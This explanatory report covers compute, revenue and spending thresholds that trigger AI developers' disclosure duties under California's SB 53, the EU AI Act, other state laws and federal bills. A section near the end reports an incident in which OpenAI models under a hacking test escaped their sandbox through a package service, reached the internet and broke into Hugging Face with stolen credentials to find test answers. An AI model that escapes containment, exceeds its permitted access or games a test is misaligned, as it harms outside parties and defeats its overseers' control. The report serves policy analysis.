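# Numeric thresholds for when AI developers must disclose changes to training or safety practices

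## What must be disclosed, and what a numeric threshold does

Several laws on advanced AI require the companies that build the largest models to report on them to a government office, the public, or both. Some of these duties begin when a company trains a model above a certain size. Others begin when the company later changes the model, the way it tests the model for dangers, or the document in which it promised to do that testing. A numeric threshold is a number that determines when such a duty begins, such as an amount of computation, a sum of money, or a percentage.

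A hypothetical company trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, releases it in the spring and publishes a report on its risks. In the autumn it trains the same model further on programming problems, using another 10^25 operations. Because a rival is about to release a model, the company also cuts its tests for biological-weapons risk from six weeks to two. The safety document on its website promises thorough testing before each major release but doesn't specify how long the tests should last, and the company leaves it unchanged. Does the company have to disclose the extra training or the shorter tests?

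The extra training is 5% of the original, and the testing period is two thirds shorter. In California, where many leading developers are based, neither percentage determines whether the developer must disclose these changes.

### Three kinds of change

A change to a model or its training alters the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) both do this. A change to deployment or safety practice can leave the parameters unchanged and alter other things, such as who may use the model, which requests a filter blocks, or how much time testers have. A change to a safety framework is an edit to the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and manages severe risks.

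California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) treats changes to models, safety frameworks and practices differently. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not directly require developers to disclose a change in practice, but such a change comes to light indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report. A breach of the framework can cost up to a million dollars, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and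 Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR.

In the hypothetical case, the company changed its model and its testing but not its framework. An outsider who watched only the company's website would learn nothing about these changes until the next transparency report, which the company must publish only if the model counts as "substantially modified" after its autumn training.

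Regulators want developers to disclose changes because risk reports go out of date. A report covers the model as it was tested, under the safeguards in place at the time, and later training can add abilities that nobody tested for. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature added that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient, and that the state needed timely information to respond if dangerous capabilities appeared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, warns that incident-reporting systems in other fields have sometimes set their criteria so broadly that useful reports were lost among the rest. The same could happen with reports of changes, since developers adjust their models and procedures all the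 time, so disclosure rules have to distinguish the changes that warrant a notice from those that don't.

### Training compute

AI laws most often draw such a line using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is an amount rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

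Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with the Nvidia A100, a processor that many developers have used for AI. One A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations. A real training run would take longer because it never sustains the theoretical peak.

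For many large language models there is a short way to estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which a developer cuts its training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more when the training program works back from the error to correct the parameters. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, works through a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

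6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is a small model by the standards of these laws, at less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for the most heavily regulated models.

The same formula gives the size of a change. If the developer later trains this model on another 300 billion tokens, that adds about 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 9% of the original compute. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the percentage is the number of new tokens divided by the number of original tokens.

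The shortcut suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For other models, a developer can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips reach. The Commission applies this method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. Assuming a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% use, it gets about 10^23 FLOP. It accepts any method whose result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. That tolerance hardly matters for a model far above a legal threshold, but it is a problem for measuring changes, because the 9% retraining above is smaller than the error the Commission allows in the original figure.

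The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for safety evaluations does not count, and neither does compute used for failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 against counting the compute used for fine-tuning or anything else after the main training run. They estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of a model's original compute, and they thought it impractical to measure again after every round, particularly when other companies did the fine-tuning. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements after the main run can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If those estimates are right, the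 compute used to change a model can be a poor guide to how much the model has changed. The EU and California, however, both count fine-tuning towards the total.

### Coverage thresholds and change thresholds

The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Both figures applied until the Secretary set others. The companies had to report current and planned training, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful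 Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The EU's AI Act, which had by then been in force for almost six months, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". California reused the 10^26 figure in SB 53 in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 again addressed advanced models at the federal level, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its oversight of them as voluntary.

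All the compute figures in that history are coverage thresholds, which determine which models or developers a law applies to. The $500 million in annual revenue that makes a Californian developer "large" is also a coverage threshold. A change threshold determines whether a developer already covered by the law must disclose a particular change. Current AI law has many coverage thresholds but very few change thresholds. When a duty does depend on a change, the law usually describes that change with an adjective such as "material" or "substantial" rather than a number.

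A change can carry a model over a coverage threshold, but only once. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run, so a model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold when its developer adds another 10^25. The company in the invented case started at 2 × 10^26, already above the threshold, and could double that figure without reaching another compute threshold in the statute.

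The company must instead rely on its own judgement. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer determines that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report, so the company applies its own test to the 5% of extra training. It must also decide whether the shorter testing, at two weeks, still counts as "thorough". If it decides that it does, it has complied with its framework, and the 30-day rule does not apply because the framework's text has not changed. Even a new transparency report need not say how long the tests lasted. The law requires summaries of the assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

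The EU treats the retraining similarly. The Commission considers anything a developer does to its own model after the main training run to be part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing risks, but the extra 10^25 FLOP does not create a new model that requires a new notification.

The Commission does set a numeric threshold for downstream modifiers, companies that alter a model another company built. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the invented case, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly seven times what the autumn training used. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set a similar threshold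 for any developer by treating a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The autumn training would have been below that threshold too.

### The five parts of a threshold

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. That definition is enough for a coverage threshold, but a rule about changes needs more detail. It can be divided into five parts: the quantity, the baseline the developer measures it against, the level that triggers the duty to disclose, the period over which changes count, and who must be notified and by when.

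| Rule | Quantity | Baseline | Level | Time window | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Operations in training | None | More than 10^26 | All training | Federal government, on an ongoing basis |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute | None | More than 10^25 FLOP | All training | European Commission, within two weeks |
| EU guidelines, downstream modifiers | Compute of the modification | Original model's training compute | More than one third | None | European Commission, if the original model poses systemic risk |
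| SB 53, safety frameworks | None | The existing framework | "Material" | None | The public, within 30 days |

The baseline and the window can determine whether a developer must report a change, even when the percentage threshold stays the same. Suppose a developer retrains a model five times in a year, each time with 10% of the original compute, under a rule that requires a notice above 30%. If the rule counts each retraining separately, the developer never has to report. If it counts all retraining since the original model, the fourth retraining brings the total to 40% and a notice is due. If it counts all retraining since the last report, a notice is also due after the fourth, but the total then returns to zero.

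Disclosure deadlines differ. SB 53 requires the transparency report before or at deployment, but gives a developer up to 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version. In the EU, a provider has two weeks to give notice, starting when a model meets the 10^25 threshold or when the provider knows that it will, which can be before training has finished. A developer can work this out in advance because it knows roughly how much compute it has budgeted. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this is a particular advantage of compute, since test results are available only once there is a model to test, and usage figures only after release.

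No row of the table covers the cut from six weeks of testing to two. To add one, a legislator would first have to choose a quantity to measure. Weeks are the obvious choice because anyone can count them, but the company could wait another month before release, run no further tests, and report six weeks again.

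## Compute thresholds that bring a developer under the law

The EU's coverage threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. A developer that plans to exceed the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, usually before training starts. California does not require developers to announce that they have crossed its threshold, and their first report on a model is due when they release it.

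### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act's lighter duties start far below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is "general-purpose" if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it cannot perform a wide range of tasks. The provider of a general-purpose model (the Act's term for the company that puts it on the European market) must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It does not have to notify the Commission that the model exists.

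Providers must notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before they start a large training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks from that point to give notice. If it is lower, they must track actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life, including any training after release, and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed the threshold.

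The notice gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider estimated it. The provider can argue in the same notice that the model does not belong among the most advanced despite its compute. It may support this with test results, or with forecasts if the model does not exist yet, and it carries the burden of proof. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept added safeguards as grounds for claiming that a model poses no systemic risk, since it regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk.

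If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if there is a "substantial change" in the facts behind the decision, a general standard for which the guidelines set no number.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its published answers on the guidelines. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed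 to enforcing the Act as they describe.

### What counts towards the total

Suppose a developer plans a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and trains it on 40 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well above the EU's threshold and a little under half of California's. The guidelines call this calculation the architecture-based method because it derives the number of operations from the model's design. Their formula for dense models uses the total number of parameters. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The guidelines also give a more general version of the method, which multiplies the operations in one pass through the model by the number of passes. For a mixture of experts, this amounts to using the active parameters. If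 the model in the example had 2 trillion parameters in total and the developer entered that figure by mistake, the estimate would be 4.8 × 10^26, almost five times California's threshold.

Tokens count each time the model trains on them. In one of the Commission's examples, a model makes 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so the formula uses about 10 trillion tokens.

The hardware-based method, which starts from the chips and their time in use, can check that figure. If the developer uses 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for which the guidelines assume a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and they run at 40% of that for 70 days, the result is:

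20,000 × (6.05 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The two methods agree here because the example uses convenient numbers. In practice, the least reliable input is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, because the developer has to measure or assume it. At 36% utilisation instead of 40%, the same chips and 70 days give 4.3 × 10^25 operations. If a developer changes the number of chips during training, it calculates each period separately and adds the results. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips generally do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that switches to it can reach a threshold in fewer days.

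Which compute a developer counts can matter more than how it estimates the amount. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that builds on an existing model's parameters, or merges several models, must also count the compute that went into those earlier models.

The rules are more lenient for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model. It must count the compute used to generate the outputs, unless they are publicly accessible, but this is usually much less. For example, a model with a trillion active parameters would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. A developer could therefore use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train the large model and still keep the small model's counted compute below 10^25 FLOP.

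The exclusions also cover training auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and repeating intermediate calculations to save memory. A developer that uses the hardware-based method may have to subtract the repeated calculations, because that method's total includes them.

Reinforcement learning makes the count harder. Suppose the developer in the example applies 5.5 × 10^25 operations of it after the main run:

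4.8 × 10^25 + 5.5 × 10^25 = 1.03 × 10^26

That total is 3% above California's threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task and then learns from them. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter and learning from it takes roughly six, so if the developer trains on every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, or about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Excluding generation would reduce the total to 8.9 × 10^25, below the threshold.

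The Commission's guidelines suggest that attempts generated during reinforcement learning count towards the 10^25 threshold, because they include compute used to generate private training data even when the developer discards the data. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but has no comparable list of what to count within it, so a developer near 10^26 has to decide for itself. It should probably count the attempts, since generating them is part of reinforcement learning in any ordinary sense of the term.

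The Commission's 30% margin of error adds to the uncertainty. For a model reported at 4.8 × 10^25, the true figure could be from 3.4 to 6.2 × 10^25, which is still above the EU's line. But a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 might have used 1.04 × 10^25, and any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves it unclear which side of the line the model is on. The same margin around 1.03 × 10^26 would run from 0.72 to 1.34 × 10^26, on both sides of California's threshold. California has not adopted the 30% margin or any other, so its threshold looks more exact than the measurements developers will compare with it.

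### California and the laws that resemble it

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the legislative record in Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). The law covers a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or has begun to train one and intends to use that many. A company can come under the law on the first day of a training run, months before its total passes 10^26. The statute does not require the company to report the start date to the state.

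All frontier developers must publish a transparency report at deployment. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as harm following the theft of a model's parameters, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Kodama and Chen note that the deadline is 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries matter most for unreleased models, which have no transparency report. If a small developer trained a model without releasing it and had no incidents, the state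 would receive no routine information about it under SB 53.

The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer's status changes on 1 January. A company whose sales pass $500 million in May 2027 becomes large on 1 January 2028 if it has also met the compute test. The statute sets no separate grace period for the framework, so a developer that expects to qualify needs to have its framework ready by that date.

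New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue figures. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and it has since become law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as similar to the other two states' laws, except that it alone requires third-party audits. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have used California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

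South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely it could cause harm. A company whose system meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who decides the details of submission. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notice, and its compute test has no revenue tier.

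### Bills before Congress

Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. The House bill that has come closest to a national standard began in June 2026 as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, used California's figures for both compute and revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the single revenue threshold with two tiers.

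The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The copy on Rep. Lori Trahan's website misprints the figure as "10✖26", but her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives it correctly.

A frontier developer becomes "large" under the bill when, together with its affiliates, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It becomes "very large" at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Spending includes the cost of training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it.

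These tests would sort companies differently from California's. A company that sells $600 million of AI services a year and spends $300 million a year on development is large under California's tests. It would not be large under the FRONTIER Act, because its spending over three years comes to only $900 million. A start-up with $20 million in annual sales and $400 million in annual spending is small under California's tests but would be large under the bill, with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over three years. The bill's tests are better suited to a developer that raises a lot of money before it has many customers.

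All frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and publish a safety framework. The framework would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after the developer first qualified as large, whichever came later. The bill applies the revenue and spending tests on the first day of each month. If, some years after enactment, a developer already above the compute and revenue thresholds passed $1 billion in spending on 12 March, it would become large on 1 April and have until 30 June to publish its framework.

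The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. A higher threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule. The EU gives the Commission broader power to adjust its threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators as algorithms and hardware improve.

The July text may change. On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised that the bill text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers. The updated version, as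 summarized, would let more protective state laws stand, so a developer would still have to track California's threshold as well as the federal one.

The update would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Until the new text appears, the July bill is the only version with thresholds in statutory language, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

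Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill with a compute threshold of 10^25, the same as the EU's. The bill follows a policy framework the company published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers only developers with AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both of its financial tests. Covered developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The lower compute threshold would bring in smaller models, but a start-up that trained one could remain exempt by staying below both of the framework's financial thresholds.

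The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) measures compute in dollars. It would cover a system that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, if the company offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that operators would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

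Because the bill's threshold is set in dollars, a developer can use more compute before the bill applies if chip prices fall. The main run in the worked example takes about 34 million chip-hours. It would cost $67 million at an assumed cloud price of $2 an hour, which is below the threshold, and $118 million at $3.50, which is above it.

| Rule | Compute | Revenue | AI spending | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
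| SB 53, large developers | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | None | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Previous 36 months |
| Anthropic's draft | 10^25 | More than $500 million from AI, or the spending test | More than $1 billion on research, or the revenue test | One year |
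| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million at cloud prices | At least $500 million from the system | None | Previous year, for revenue |

Two more proposals appeared at the start of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. It adds that neither proposal, nor the revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

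### The dates for one model

Suppose the worked example takes place in 2027, when the New York law will also be in force. The developer has never trained a model this large. It had more than $500 million in revenue in 2026 and intends to sell the model in Europe and the United States. At first it plans only the main run of 4.8 × 10^25 operations, and it later decides to add the reinforcement learning. Training proceeds at a steady rate.

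| Date in 2027 | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer estimates 4.8 × 10^25 for the main run | The EU's two-week period begins |
| 15 March | None | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 5 April | The main run begins | No duty under SB 53, because the planned total is below 10^26 |
| About 20 April | The total passes 10^25 | No further EU notice |
| 14 June | The main run ends at 4.8 × 10^25 | None |
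| 16 August | Reinforcement learning begins, with a planned total of 1.03 × 10^26 | SB 53 covers the developer, on the stricter reading |
| About 30 October | The total passes 10^26 | SB 53 covers the developer on any reading |
| 1 December | The developer releases the model | Last day to publish California's transparency report |

It is unclear whether coverage begins in August because SB 53 covers a developer once it has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning counts towards that total, so the natural reading is that coverage begins on 16 August, when the developer starts a stage of training that it expects to take the model past that threshold. The developer could argue that no frontier model exists until the count passes 10^26 in late October. The eleven-week difference matters because this developer is large. From the day the law covers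 it, it must have a published safety framework and report any critical incident within 15 days.

If the developer had planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning, its March notice to the Commission would have given 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the full total to two significant figures, and SB 53 would have covered it from 5 April. Two developers that train identical models can therefore come under California's law more than four months apart, depending on what each planned at the start.

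New York's compute and revenue tests would cover the developer at about the same time as California's. South Korea's threshold applies to cumulative compute, which passes 10^26 at the end of October, but its duties would apply only if the developer offered the system there and the system met the decree's other conditions. If Anthropic's draft were law, the main run would meet its compute test without any reinforcement learning, and the developer would be covered if more than $500 million of its revenue came from AI.

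The developer could also release the model in July, after the main run, and then continue training it. The July version would not need a transparency report in California, because its training compute would be below 10^26. The December version would need one because it would be the developer's first frontier model, whether or not the later training counted as a "substantial modification". The EU would treat the two versions as one model, which the developer reported in March.

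## Whether compute thresholds still catch the leading models

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model, so some of the most capable models of 2026 fell below it.

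### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for scaling safely, explained on the same day what it meant for regulation. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that some of the models used much less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs barely grow.

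Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it can't be certain because developers usually keep their compute figures secret. If Anthropic is right, the 10^26 rule could require a less efficient company to report on a model without requiring Anthropic to report on an equally capable one.

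Kaplan was mainly answering a different proposal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that the industry adopt pretraining loss as a common speed limit. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures its errors, so a lower figure is better. Kaplan compared losses for several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

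| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Kaplan argues that large-scale reinforcement learning can cause such gaps by making a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 or o3 but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

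Training compute is a better measure than loss in one respect, because California and the EU both count reinforcement learning towards the total. But they count every operation equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one spent on pretraining. A developer that shifts some compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning could build a better model with the same total, or an equally good one with less.

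### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish's example of what a 10^26 threshold can miss was a break-in at Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026 and said an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

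OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack took more than 17,000 automated actions over a few hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

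McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26-operation threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents involving frontier models, and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, regardless of what it does. It is hard to establish whether this explains the Hugging Face case. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures, and neither Arnold and Llerena nor KQED gives the compute of the models involved.

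OpenAI might not have had to report the incident even if every model involved was far above the threshold. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face incident arguably involved such deception outside such an evaluation, but whether it demonstrated that much risk is doubtful, since the break-in injured nobody and cost little. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the statutory wording, because OpenAI designed its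 test to measure hacking inside the sandbox, not to provoke an escape.

The incident therefore had to meet two conditions before it had to be reported to California, one about the model and one about the harm. A plan that the governor's office published in November 2026 would relax the second. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the usual deadline would fall from 15 days to two. If the legislature made that change without changing the definition of a frontier model, companies would still not have to report an escape by a model trained with just under 10^26 operations.

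Other laws apply regardless of training compute. Wiblin notes that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attacks. But a lawsuit begins after the harm is known, and disclosure laws are meant to inform the state earlier.

### Duties that depend on the model

California's definition of a frontier developer, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, covers anyone who "has trained" a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it sets no date when that status ends. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models were below this threshold, which suggests that at least one was not. One such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer.

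That status alone requires frontier developers to protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk and to tell them of their rights (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Large frontier developers must also have a safety framework and review it every year.

Other duties apply only to frontier models. They include the transparency reports and the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to the state. The safety framework only has to cover the developer's frontier models, although a company can write it more broadly.

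Suppose a large developer trained one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and releases three better ones in 2027, each trained with 6 × 10^25. It remains a frontier developer and must keep its framework on its website. But none of the three new models needs a transparency report, and the developer can leave them out of its summaries to the state. If it has withdrawn the 2025 model, its framework may not apply to any model in use.

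A rival that reached the same capabilities without exceeding 10^26 would have none of these duties. The legislature foresaw part of this problem, warning in the findings of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It did not mention frontier models below the threshold.

For now, the practical loss is smaller than the legal one because Anthropic voluntarily publishes "system cards", which report on a model's abilities and safety tests. IT之家 quotes misalignment scores from four recent cards, covering models from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. But a company can shorten or drop these reports at any time, and California could not penalise it for doing so.

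### The case against a lower line

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, argues instead that a threshold of 10^25 is far below the frontier and would burden smaller firms.

Epoch AI's *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025) identifies OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above that threshold, and training at that scale had become ordinary for serious commercial models.

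Crossing the threshold also costs a modest amount. On the assumptions used earlier for Nvidia H100 chips (40% utilisation and $2 an hour), 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the price will fall as chips improve. The start-up would then have to hire people to assess catastrophic risks, write the reports and answer the regulator's questions, and those costs don't shrink with the size of the company. Its model might still be no more capable than one anyone can already download.

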